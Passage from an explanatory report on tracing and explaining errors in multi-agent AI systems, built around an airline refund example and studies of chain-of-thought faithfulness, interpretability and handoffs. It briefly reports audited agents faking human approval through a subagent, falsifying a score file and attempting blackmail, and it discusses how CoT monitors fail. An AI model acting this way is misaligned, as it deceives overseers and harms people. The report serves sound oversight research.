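Engineers can replay a run in two ways. The first is to feed the stored model outputs and tool results back into the surrounding software, which should reproduce the run if the record is complete. This tests the record and the software but reveals nothing new about the model's choices. The second is to query the model again, which may produce a different result even if they have stored everything listed in the first table.

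One reason is that language models usually generate text partly at random. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random process, does not fully solve this, since OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result. Providers may also serve different versions of a model under one name. OpenTelemetry's conventions therefore have separate fields for the model requested (for example, "gpt-4") and the model that responded ("gpt-4-0613").

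The agent's surroundings change too. W3C notes that it is difficult to describe the provenance of a daily weather report when its source data change from day to day. If the airline has since reworded its fare page, a new run of step 3 will read the new wording unless somebody kept a copy of the old page.

Small differences compound over a run, as errors do. If each of the refund's 12 steps had an independent 95% chance of repeating, the whole run would repeat only 54% of the time. Rare errors are even harder to reproduce. If the intake agent misreads this page 5% of the time, an investigator needs 45 reruns of step 3 for a 90% chance of seeing the error at least once. A single replay in which the agent reads the page correctly is therefore weak evidence that it did so in the original run.

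### From a trace to an explanation in six steps

Few people affected by an agent's decision could read even a short trace. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, propose a way to turn one into an explanation for ordinary users. It has six steps:

1. Normalise the trace. The method converts the agent's log into a uniform series of steps, each with an action and the observations that go with it. It labels each observation as a user query, tool input, tool output, reflection, error or final response, which keeps what the agent wrote apart from what its surroundings returned.
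2. Split the goal into requirements. These are the smallest conditions that somebody could check separately. Some concern the content of the answer and others its format.
3. Extract commitments and evidence. At each step, a language model proposes which requirements the agent treated as settled, judging by the agent's next action. It also proposes which observations support them. Every proposal needs a pointer to a specific place in the trace.
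4. Validate the proposals. Fixed rules discard any pointer that leads nowhere or to the wrong type of observation. An optional further check asks whether the cited text really entails the requirement.
5. Compare commitments with evidence. Fixed rules give each requirement one of eight labels.
6. Narrate. A language model writes an explanation of each step and a summary of the run, using only the structured report from the earlier steps.

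Without the optional check in step 4, the extracting model could cite the fare page as support for "refundable", and the pointer would pass because the page is in the trace.

The labels depend on whether the agent acted as if the requirement were settled and on two types of evidence. Internal evidence is what the agent produces, such as its reflections or the text it sends to a tool. External evidence is feedback from the agent's environment, such as tool results.

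| Agent treats it as settled | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully Grounded | Concordant |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self Grounded | Concordant |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally Grounded | Concordant |
| No | No | No | Genuine Gap | Concordant |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | Mismatch |
| No | Yes | No | Missed Internal Evidence | Mismatch |
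| No | No | Yes | Missed External Evidence | Mismatch |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed Recognition | Mismatch |

### The refund's wrong note passes the comparison

Step 3 of the refund has the requirement "the fare is refundable", and the intake agent proceeds as if this were established. The agent's own note supports the requirement, but the page it retrieved does not. The label is therefore Self Grounded, which counts as concordant under the scheme, even though this is the error that cost the airline $640.

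The scheme misses it for two reasons. First, it marks each type of evidence as either "satisfied" or "open", and "open" is used both when a page contradicts the requirement and when there is no page at all. Allowing a third value, "contradicted", for each type would separate the two cases but raise the number of combinations from 8 to 18. Second, the scheme accepts the agent's own statement as evidence, so an agent can ground a claim just by writing it down.

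Vineis and colleagues aim to identify mismatches between an agent's behaviour and the evidence in its trace, though they say they do not try to judge whether its final answer is correct. The refund contains such a mismatch.

The wording of the requirement also affects the label:

| Requirement | Settled | Internal | External | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fare is refundable | Yes | Yes | No | Self Grounded |
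| The fare is non-refundable | No | No | Yes | Missed External Evidence |
| Find out whether the fare is refundable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully Grounded |

Only the second wording exposes the error. The third gives the best label, because the page does settle the question, though not in the way the agent thought. In their experiments, Vineis and colleagues derived all the requirements from the user's request at the start. A customer's request for a refund gives the method no reason to choose the second wording, and if she doesn't mention the fare rules, the report might contain no requirement about them. The framework can also add requirements during a run, which might help.

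The handoff makes this problem worse because the payment agent receives the summary from outside. In a trace of that agent's work alone, the word "refundable" would probably count as external evidence, and the method would then label the same unsupported claim Externally Grounded. To prevent this, the method would have to follow the claim back to its original source, as a provenance graph does.

The labels could still be useful to the airline if it applied a stricter rule than the scheme does, such as refusing to send money based on any fact labeled Self Grounded. That rule would have stopped the refund before step 9, provided the method treated the whole chain as one trace.

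### How well the framework worked

Vineis and colleagues tested the framework on 548 traces of agents answering questions with tools. They generated 432 of these by running each of their own two agents on 116 questions from the GAIA benchmark and 100 from HotpotQA. One was a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and tool use, and the other a plan-and-act agent, which plans, acts and then reflects.

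The other 116 traces came from TRAIL, a public 2025 dataset of agent traces with human-annotated errors. In these traces, agents answer the same GAIA questions, but the records consist mainly of the agents' internal reasoning and do not show explicit calls to external tools.

For comparison, Vineis and colleagues gave the raw trace to a language model and asked it to explain the run directly. In 99 of the 548 cases (18.1%), the model had produced no explanation after 20 attempts. The full framework had no such failures. The 18.1% doesn't include wrong explanations. Some of the failures occurred because the trace and prompt together exceeded 250,000 tokens and hit the input limit of the free Gemini plan they used.

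Trace length probably doesn't fully explain why direct narration fails. On the same questions, it failed for 24% of the TRAIL traces and 22% of the plan-and-act traces, although Vineis and colleagues describe the TRAIL traces as shorter. When they asked the model to write the structured report from the normalised trace in a single prompt, it failed in only 2.6% of cases. Normalising the trace may therefore account for much of the improvement in reliability.

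To measure accuracy, human annotators built their own structured reports for 32 of the traces. The fidelity score is the share of requirements in these reference reports that a generated report represents correctly, counted across all steps. An entry with any wrong status, label or pointer counts as an error.

| Agent | Framework | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.90 | 0.075 |
| Plan-and-act | 0.84 | 0.057 |
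| TRAIL | 0.64 | 0.046 |

The framework did not get worse on long traces, averaging 0.94 on those with more than 30 steps, but there were only four of them. The framework did worst on TRAIL, possibly because its traces contain so little external evidence.

The single-prompt scores are very low partly because the measure is strict. When the framework's narrator wrote explanations from the single-prompt reports, people judged 87% of them to be at least partly faithful to the original trace, so a report can fail the strict comparison on nearly every entry and still support a roughly accurate explanation. But people judged only 48% of these explanations to contain all the essential information, compared with 94% of those based on the framework's own reports.

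Direct narration had the opposite problem. People judged 73% of these explanations to be complete but 46% to be unfaithful to the trace. This combination is dangerous because a reader without the trace can't spot the errors. Across 26 traces and four quality measures, people preferred the framework's explanation in 80 of 104 comparisons, rated the two equally in 23, and preferred direct narration in one.

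Vineis and colleagues also used a language model as a judge, so that they could compare explanations for many more traces. It rated the overall quality of direct narration positively in 83% of cases, compared with 22% for people. It was better at detecting unfaithful explanations when it had the framework's structured report for comparison, and found 14 of the 16 that people had rated as unfaithful. However, the published percentages imply that it flagged 34 explanations, 20 of which people considered at least partly faithful.

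These results support using a structured report as an intermediate step, but they come from a narrow test. All the tasks were question answering, and none involved approving a payment or taking over another person's work. One small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ran the two new agents, extracted the evidence and wrote all the explanations. A stronger model with a larger input limit might do much better at direct narration. People rated the explanations but did not have to use them, for example to find a mistake or decide whether to challenge an outcome.

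The human reference reports follow the framework's own schema, so a high fidelity score shows that the framework fills in its categories much as a person would, but not that they are the right categories. For example, an annotator who followed the rules correctly would also label the wrong note in the refund case Self Grounded, and the framework would get full credit for matching that label.

The commitments are also inferred. If the intake agent had looked up the customer's payment card after reading the fare page, it might have been treating the refund as due or collecting details in case it was. The lookup fits both readings, so the extracting model has to choose one.

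## The agent's stated reasons and evidence from inside the model

The refund trace cannot show why the intake agent recorded a non-refundable fare as refundable. To find out, an investigator can read the reasoning the agent wrote before it acted, ask the agent to justify itself afterwards, or examine activity inside the model. The examples below are invented.

| Evidence | What it might look like at step 3 | Main weakness |
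|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the action | "The customer was promised a refund, so this fare must be refundable" | It may leave out something that influenced the agent |
| Justification given afterwards | "The fare page listed the ticket as refundable" | The agent may be making up a likely reason |
| Activity inside the model | A pattern linked to "refundable" appears before the agent opens the page | The pattern may have no effect on the note |

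The reasoning an agent writes before an action explains that action faithfully only if it mentions the main influences on the agent and also influences the action itself. Researchers test the first condition by planting an influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it, and the second by altering the reasoning and checking whether the action changes.

### Planting an influence

In the simplest test, a researcher asks a model the same question with and without a hint, such as "I think the answer is A". If the hint changes the answer, she checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models justified biased answers without acknowledging the bias. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) cites a 2025 study that found that even models trained to reason at length acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the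 time.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out a weakness in such tests: a model that gives the hinted answer might have given it anyway. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, allow for this by sampling many answers with and without the influence. (Chain of thought, or CoT, is the usual name for the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) If the model gives a certain answer with probability p₁ when the influence is present and p₀ when it is absent, they estimate that the influence played a part in at least this fraction of those answers:

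R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

They then measure q, the fraction of the same answers in which the written reasoning uses the influence. The score is q/R, capped at 1.

Suppose the intake agent writes "refundable" in 60% of reruns with the customer's message and in 45% without it. R is (60 − 45)/60, or 25%. If the agent's reasoning relies on the message in only 5% of the runs that end in "refundable", the score is 5/25, or 0.2.

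This score describes a tendency across many runs, so it can't show whether the message influenced the run that cost the airline $640. An agent could also get a perfect score by naming everything it had read as an influence.

### Altering the reasoning

A transcript alone can't show whether a model used its reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains that finding out requires changing the reasoning and observing the effect on the answer. Mouseli and Moayedi did this in *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) with an agent that used file commands. The agent had to move unlocked log files into an archive without touching any locked file. It occasionally received an announcement that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked, so it had to work that out from the history.

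Of the two small open models tested, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it ran without reasoning, and in about 2% when it ran with reasoning.

Mouseli and Moayedi then built 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. For each history, they gave the agent the reasoning it had written for either that history or the other one in the pair. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B moved the file.

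| Reasoning supplied | File locked | File unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 18 |
| Written for this history | 0 | 45 |
| Written for the other history | 43 | 2 at most |

With the wrong reasoning, the agent moved a locked file in 43 cases, although its history showed the file was locked. This is strong evidence that the reasoning affected the action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also reports that, in simple grid worlds, agents' actions followed reasoning transplanted from other decisions.

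The other model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave similar results in these pairs, but swapping its reasoning made little difference when the file's lock had changed since the start.

Changing only the sentences that stated whether the file was locked altered the agent's move in just one pair. The agent seems to have followed the conclusions and plan in its reasoning more than the individual facts. So an investigator who finds the correct fare rule in the intake agent's reasoning shouldn't assume that the agent acted on it.

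*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) found a similar gap in agents that played poker. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write its decision in a marked field, and its action contradicted that decision only 0.7% of the time. But the decision did not always follow from the reasoning. In one hand, the agent estimated a 42% chance of winning and restated a rule that meant it should raise if that chance was above about 22%, but it then called, matching the current bet without raising.

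Contradictions like this made up a third of the errors Wang could classify, and nearly all were on the side of caution. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically cut them by about half. An airline could run a similar check without access to the model's internals by having the intake agent record the fare rule and its conclusion in separate fields. This would catch a contradiction between the two, but not a fare rule the agent had copied incorrectly.

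### Does a harder task make the reasoning more revealing?

If a model can answer a question without reasoning, its written reasoning may only justify an answer it had already reached. On a harder task, the model may need to write out intermediate steps, which people can then read. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that written reasoning is therefore a reliable guide when the model needs it to reach an answer.

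Some evidence supports the first part of the argument, that models rely more on their reasoning when tasks are harder. Jia and Mu took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

Jia and Mu had used numerical errors for the mathematics problems and misleading sentences for the others, so they also compared the same type of error across tasks. They attribute almost all of the explained variation to task difficulty. However, the type of error seems to matter too, because numerical errors led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time on hard arithmetic, while misleading sentences did so in no more than about 24% of cases on the same kind of arithmetic.

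The model matters as well. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how often individual reasoning steps mattered to an answer. Kimi-K2.5 scored 39% when sorting news by topic but only 1% on mathematics.

The second part of the argument does not hold in general. Bürger and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B patient records and had it choose among ten thyroid conditions. They looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without reasoning, so it could not simply have been justifying an answer it already had. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The model's reasoning almost never used either one.

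These percentages are based only on cases in which the attribute raised the chance of a correct answer by more than eight percentage points, not on all diagnoses. The experiments used harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, so the results may not predict how larger models behave when they break a rule.

Bürger and colleagues suggest that "necessary" can mean several things, and distinguish four levels:

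- **Level 0:** the model may not need the reasoning at all.
- **Level 1:** it needs the reasoning to reach the answer.
- **Level 2:** the factor under study can take effect only through that reasoning.
- **Level 3:** the model must also devote several consecutive steps of computation mainly to that factor.

To test whether the two attributes reached level 2, they had the model reason without an attribute and added it to the prompt only after the model had settled on an answer. Adding it this late produced 7% of the usual effect for sex and 14% for the other attribute. Most of the influence therefore seems to have passed through the reasoning, even though the reasoning did not reveal it. They expect level 3 factors to become visible if those factors require enough steps, but have not tested this.

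In the refund example, comparing the ticket's date with several fare conditions might take enough steps that the agent writes the comparison out in its reasoning. But an angry tone in the customer's message could influence every sentence the agent writes without the agent ever mentioning it.

Written reasoning can still provide useful evidence. *Learning to Be Monitored* cites research in which monitors were better at detecting cheating by coding agents when they could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions and outputs. That advantage may vary between models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

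### Asking the agent afterwards

An agent may have lost access to its earlier reasoning by the time someone asks it for an explanation. Mouseli and Moayedi note that the standard chat formats for both of their models remove earlier reasoning from the prompt. If the intake agent used such a format, it would have to infer why it wrote "refundable" from messages and tool results that the investigator can also read.

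Even an answer about a simple fact may not show what the agent is acting on. Mouseli and Moayedi asked Qwen3-8B whether particular files were locked, without letting it reason first. When a file's lock status had changed since its last explicit mention in the record, the model's answers tended to match the old status, scoring 0.28 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The answers and the agent's next command also depended on different parts of the prompt.

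In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced an internal pattern for "Spanish" with one for "French". When asked to name the language, Claude answered "French", but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Changing the pattern changed the answer, so self-reports have some connection with what happens inside the model. But the change didn't affect the writing, so a report can draw on internal activity that plays little part in the behaviour.

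In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that people come to understand models through dialogue. The model would estimate what the user knows or misunderstands and tailor its explanations accordingly. Over several turns, the user would also come to understand the model better. "Agentic" describes the method of explanation, so the model does not have to be an agent in the sense used so far.

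For example, the airline's customer might only need to know that the agent misread her fare, while an engineer would want to see the tool call and the wording of the instructions. A dialogue could help both without showing either of them the whole trace.

Zhu and colleagues object that the user's questions become part of the method, so the explanation depends on how the conversation goes. This makes explanations hard to reproduce or compare, and causes harder to isolate. An investigator who asks "What on the page made you think the fare was refundable?" is likely to get an answer about the page. If she asks about the customer's message instead, she may get a different explanation of the same note.

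Asking the agent the same questions in several separate conversations and storing the answers would partly address this objection. It would show whether the agent's account is stable, but the agent could still give the same false reason every time. Such a dialogue is most useful for suggesting causes that the investigator can test. If the agent names the customer's message as the cause, she can rerun step 3 without that message.

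### Looking inside the model

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers study them in several ways:

- **Probes** are small classifiers that researchers train to predict something from the activations, such as whether the agent will call a tool.
- **Sparse autoencoders** are networks that break activations down into a few active features from a large set. Researchers then try to work out what each feature represents.
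- **Interventions** change or remove part of the activations to see whether the output changes.

Probes and sparse autoencoders can show what information is present. An intervention is needed to test whether the model uses it.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that researchers could predict from a model's activations, before it wrote any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. When they altered the activations to reverse the choice, the model's reasoning often justified the new choice. This appears to conflict with the file experiment, in which the action followed the reasoning. The results may differ because deciding whether to call a tool is often easy, whereas the file agent had to work out which files were locked. An early prediction can also be right even if the model might still have changed its choice.

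An investigator may also learn little more from a successful probe than from the text. In the file experiment, probes on Qwen3-8B identified with 79% accuracy whether files were locked, but a classifier using only word frequencies in the prompt reached 77%. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) similarly found that none of the internal tools it tested on Qwen3-8B predicted the model's behaviour better than the transcript alone.

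Predicting behaviour from activations does not guarantee control over it either. Jia and Mu used probes to predict fairly well whether a model would follow a planted error. But even at the strongest setting, altering activations along the directions the probes had found changed the outcome in only about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the error.

### An agent that approved its own action

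In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined agent actions from a pre-release safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Their method, the Jacobian lens, lists words that the current activations make the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

To build it, they measured how small changes in activations at one layer of the model affect the final layer. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. For new activations h, the lens gives each word a score:

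scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

W is the matrix the model uses to convert its final activations into word scores. The norm function rescales the result, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

In one case, an agent had a subagent approve its action and then used the approval as if a person had given it. The lens listed "fake" and "fraud" while the agent was writing the message, and "unsafe" when it took the action. In another case, an agent was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead. The lens listed "manipulation" as the agent wrote the false numbers.

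A good execution trace would show that the approval came from a subagent. The lens provides some evidence that the agent had not mistaken the subagent for a person. However, "fake" could refer here to the approval, the whole scenario or both. Gurnee and colleagues interpret it elsewhere as a sign that a model recognised a staged test or false search results.

They used an intervention to test their interpretation in only one of six scenarios. In that scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant with an opportunity to blackmail an executive. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 after they removed patterns for "fake", "fictional" and similar words. This suggests that recognising the situation as artificial was one reason the model behaved well. The readings from the self-approved action lack this kind of causal support.

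The lens also covers only concepts that match a single unit of the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might not produce patterns that the lens can detect. The method requires access to activations, so an airline that used a closed model would normally need the model's provider to apply it.

### What one step leaves out

Like attribution scores, the agent's stated reasons and readings from inside the model could at best lead from the payment at step 9 back to the summary, not to the mistake at step 3.

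Agents can also carry reasoning forward in memory. Mouseli and Moayedi examined 75 cases in which an agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, but a later event locked it. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when it still had its notes and in 10 without them. With both the notes and new reasoning, it still moved the file in 21. An explanation of the final move would have to include when the agent wrote the note and what changed afterwards. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that agents may also store unfaithful reasoning in memory, where it can influence later decisions.

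Tools create a similar problem. If a fare database returns the wrong rule and the model applies it correctly, both the model's reasoning and its activations may look normal. An investigator would have to check the database to find the error.

With several agents, she also needs to know which messages each one received and how it interpreted them. Zhu and colleagues say that existing methods do not show which messages agents misunderstood or whether they shared the same context. Even a complete explanation of the intake agent's mistake at step 3 would not show why the summary at step 7 had no place for the fare page, because the person who designed the summary made that choice before the customer asked for a refund.

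## How work passes from one agent to the next

In the refund example, the intake agent retrieved the fare page at step 3, but the payment agent never saw it. How the intake agent handed over the work at step 7 determined what the payment agent could check. The intake agent could have passed on its full history, a free-text summary or a structured record, or it could have updated the customer's case and left the payment agent to work from that.

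### Four ways to pass on work

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, compared these options using coding agents. They interrupted one agent partway through fixing a software bug, then gave a second agent the half-finished files, either alone or with one of three accounts of the earlier work.

| What the sender passes on | What the receiver may lack |
|---|---|
| Changed files only | Why the sender changed anything, what it tested and what failed |
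| Full history | A quick way to tell useful evidence from dead ends |
| Summary | Exact commands, warnings and doubts that the writer left out |
| Structured record | Anything that has no field |

With "changed files only" in the refund case, the payment agent would open the customer's case and find the word "refundable" with no reason attached.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults with tests that check each repair. KC and Budathoki interrupted the first agent after its first edit, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. They obtained 181 handoff points from 75 tasks. Each of three successor models made one attempt for each combination of handoff point and format. The table shows the share of attempts that ended in a working repair and the median number of events (actions by the agent or results returned to it).

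| Successor | Files only | Full history | Summary | Structured record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4%, 99 events | 52.5%, 41 | 51.4%, 53 | 50.8%, 55 |
| Gemma | 42.5%, 49 events | 49.2%, 21 | 44.2%, 33 | 43.6%, 39 |
| Devstral | 34.3%, 175 events | 49.2%, 73 | 43.6%, 123 | 44.8%, 125 |

All three accounts saved the successor a lot of work but had less effect on whether it succeeded. For Qwen and Gemma, the gains in success from summaries and structured records were not statistically significant. The full history did best throughout, but it lengthened the median opening prompt from about 7,200 characters to 87,000, compared with about 10,000 for a summary or structured record.

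History helped most when the first agent had already seen a test fail. History raised Devstral's success rate from 19.4% to 38.7% at those points, although there were only 31 of them. From the files alone, a successor can see an edit but not which test prompted it.

The structured record did about as well as the free-text summary, with results within about one percentage point of each other for every successor. In one task, the structured record left the test status unclear and the successor failed, while the summary and the full history both led to a repair. In another task, only the structured record led to a repair. Each was tried only once per task, so either result could be chance. The stronger reason to use fixed fields is that a person or a program can see when one is empty.

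KC and Budathoki also told every successor agent to treat the account as historical evidence and check it against the files. The payment agent in the refund example had no such instruction and nothing to check the summary against.

### Summaries built on summaries

In a longer chain, each agent may summarise the previous agent's summary. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured the resulting loss with 56 small text games that had hidden rules. Each game's rules fit into a 300-character description. A reference model reached the goal in 95.8% of attempts with this description and in 0.6% without it, so agents that failed mostly lacked knowledge rather than skill.

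In one condition, a single agent made eight attempts and kept its whole history. In another, a chain of eight agents made one attempt each, and each agent left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight attempts, the chain had reached the level that the single agent reached after about four.

Liu then let the writer of each note read the complete record of earlier attempts, while the next player still received only 300 characters. This recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where the loss was largest. Selecting games by the size of the loss may exaggerate the recovery, because some of that loss will be due to chance. But the notes also improved. Those written by one model, gpt-6.1-sol, contained 47% of a game's facts when the model could read the record and 24% when it could not. Passing the whole record to each new player removed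 the loss, so changing agents did no harm in itself.

Telling the agent writing the handoff to keep a structured ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open made little difference. An agent can't record something it has not worked out, whatever the format. The intake agent believed the fare was refundable and would probably have entered that on any form. A company with a long chain of agents would do better to have each one write its handoff from the stored trace than from the last summary.

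A handoff can also keep a result but omit its uncertainty, and *LProp* (2026) warns that later steps may then treat a tentative judgement as reliable. A confidence score is short enough to pass on, but it leaves out the alternatives. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that searches the web and passes on its query, the results and an answer. The receiver can read all of these without learning that the agent was unsure whether one search was enough.

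### Warnings that no longer stop anything

An agent can also receive a doubt in a handoff and fail to act on it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied office tasks in which some condition had to be met before an agent could act. In one, an agent had to send a document to a vendor, but a reviewing agent noticed that the required security approval was missing. The handoff then described the approval as a formality, and the next agent acknowledged that it was missing but asked to send the document anyway.

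Sun and colleagues used only cases in which the reviewer had identified the problem correctly. When the handoff deferred responsibility for the problem, it weakened or lost the restriction in 76.7% of cases, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. Repeated compression damaged more handoffs (97.2%) but led to fewer forbidden actions (31.9%), so a run that ends acceptably may still contain a bad handoff.

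They then repaired 64 damaged handoffs by adding four fields: a stop label, the unmet condition, who could resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. It fell only to 7.0% when they left out the stop label, but still fell to zero when they left out any one of the other fields. In a separate test, adding only the stop label reduced the rate from 81.2% to zero, whereas adding only the unmet condition left it at 73.4%.

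The experiment exaggerates how readily an agent would ignore a warning. The receiving agent's basic instructions were to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for caveats. The repairs also changed the recommended action where necessary, so the agent may have been following a new recommendation. Still, the results are a good reason to write "do not pay until somebody has checked the fare" instead of just "fare not checked". A separate instruction to check authorisation reduced forbidden actions to 1.6% with no repair to the handoff, so an airline could reasonably use both.

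### A handoff record for step 7

The refund's handoff could have looked like this:

| Field | Entry | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The fare is refundable and the customer is due $640 | Intake agent |
| Evidence | The page from step 3, including the words "This fare is non-refundable" | Software, from the stored trace |
| Doubts | Nobody has compared the claim with the page. Do not pay until somebody has | Software, until a person or program records a check |
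| Authority | The employee may approve the amount. The payments manager decides whether a fare qualifies | The airline, in advance |
| Receiver | The payment agent, on behalf of a named payments manager who has agreed to answer for payments of this kind | The airline, in advance |

The evidence field would have exposed the error, because it puts "non-refundable" directly below the claim that the fare is refundable. This depends on who fills in the field, since the intake agent would probably have repeated its mistake if it had described the page in its own words. KC and Budathoki divide their records in a similar way. Software enters the changed files and the latest test result, while a model describes its understanding of the problem and what remains uncertain.

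Software may be unable to identify which sentence of a long page matters. The intake agent could select one for the software to copy, but an agent that misread the page might select the wrong one. Attaching the whole page is safer, though it gives the receiver more to read.

The doubts field would not have helped if only the intake agent had filled it in, because that agent had no doubts to report. The authority and receiver fields specify who had to find out whether the fare was refundable, which the original handoff left open, but they cannot show that it was non-refundable either.

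A structured format does not guarantee any of this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chatbot that asks a booking agent in plain text for flights to Sydney but leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from the head office. A form with a field for the airport would reveal that gap, but a yes-or-no box for "refundable" would still have passed on the intake agent's mistake, as the summary did.

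A system can also pass only the record from one agent to the next. In *MarkovSim* (2026), which plans and runs engineering simulations, an engineer approves the problem specification and then the simulation plan. The agent that carries out the work receives the plan but not the specification, so each step has to contain everything the agent needs.

*Beyond Prompt-to-App* (2026) proposes six fields for recording handoffs in software that helps teachers build learning tools. They include what changed at each handoff, which model, template, rule or reviewer was responsible, and how to contest or repair the result. At step 7, such a record would show that the summary template dropped the fare page, which would lead an investigator to whoever designed the template. Nobody had built or tested the scheme when the proposal appeared.

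### Planner, executor and critic

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested whether structured handoffs make a pipeline more accurate. In each pipeline, a planner proposed an answer, an executor answered after seeing the proposal, and a critic reviewed the executor's answer and gave the final one. The test used 127 programming problems from PythonIO, 283 logic problems from LogiQA and 263 standardised exam questions from AGIEval, all multiple choice.

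Barrak assigned GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to the roles in eight configurations. (One passage of the paper names Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude Sonnet 4.) In the simple version, each agent passed on the question and a one-letter answer. In the accountable version, the pipeline also validated each output, passed it on in a consistent format and recorded it. "Accountable" here means traceable to a stage, since no person or organisation accepted the handoffs. The table gives the accuracy of both versions on PythonIO and the change in percentage points on the other two sets.

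| Planner, executor, critic | PythonIO, simple | PythonIO, accountable | Change on AGIEval | Change on LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o, GPT-4o | 73.23% | 88.98% | +19.78 | −0.10 |
| GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 99.21% | 99.21% | +9.50 | +0.99 |
| Claude, GPT-4o, Claude | 63.78% | 96.85% | −2.28 | +1.34 |
| Claude, Claude, Claude | 61.42% | 97.64% | +0.76 | −0.07 |
| Claude, Gemini, Gemini | 99.21% | 98.43% | −0.76 | +0.64 |
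| Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o | 71.65% | 99.21% | +5.33 | +2.41 |
| Gemini, Gemini, GPT-4o | 71.65% | 98.43% | +1.15 | +3.76 |
| Gemini, Gemini, Gemini | 99.21% | 99.21% | +1.91 | +3.82 |

The largest gain is 36.22 points, for the all-Claude pipeline on PythonIO. On LogiQA, the changes in the paper's table range from −0.10 to +3.82 points. The table gives the Gemini, Gemini, GPT-4o pipeline a gain of 3.76 points on LogiQA, but the paper's text gives 6.99. The text is probably right, because its accuracy figure for that pipeline, 85.51%, is 242 of 283 questions, whereas the table's 82.28% does not match any whole number of questions.

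To trace errors, Barrak compared each stage's answer with the correct one. An agent *repairs* an answer if it receives a wrong one and returns the right one, and *harms* an answer if it does the reverse. When the final answer is wrong, the following rules identify the origin of the error:

| Planner | Executor | Critic | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Right | Wrong | Critic |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Executor |
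| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Planner |

If the intake agent were the planner, the payment agent the executor and the checking agent the critic, all three stages would be wrong and the rules would attribute the error to the intake agent. That seems a fair account of where the error began. But the rules never count failing to correct an earlier mistake as a fault, so neither the payment agent nor the checking agent would be blamed.

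The rules also need the correct answer, which a company would not normally have while its agents are working. Barrak suggests substitutes such as software tests or verifier agents, but finding the faulty step is much harder without the correct answer.

The published repair rates are also easy to misread, because they are shares of all the answers an executor received, including those that were already right. Claude's rate as executor, 10.01%, is the highest in the study. Barrak describes the rates as covering all the experiments, but they probably cover AGIEval alone, since every rate matches a whole number of AGIEval questions and most match no whole number for the three sets combined. On that reading, Claude repaired 79 of 789 answers, and most of the others were right when it received them. The planners' error rates suggest that Claude received about 160 wrong answers and repaired roughly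 half.

The same calculation changes the ranking of the other two executors. Gemini's rate is 1.27% and GPT-4o's is 2.28%, but Gemini received far fewer errors and seems to have repaired a larger share of them (about 14%, compared with 8%). Barrak's description of Gemini as a weak corrector may partly reflect the accuracy of the planners before it.

### Did the handoffs cause the gains?

Barrak attributes the higher accuracy to the structured handoff. The records of each stage make it possible to check this explanation, because the planner answers before it receives anything from another agent. In the next table, the planner column averages over all the accountable pipelines in which the model was planner. The other pipeline columns show the configuration in which one model filled all three roles.

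| Model and question set | Alone | Simple pipeline | Planner in accountable pipelines | Accountable pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, PythonIO | 69.3% | 73.2% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
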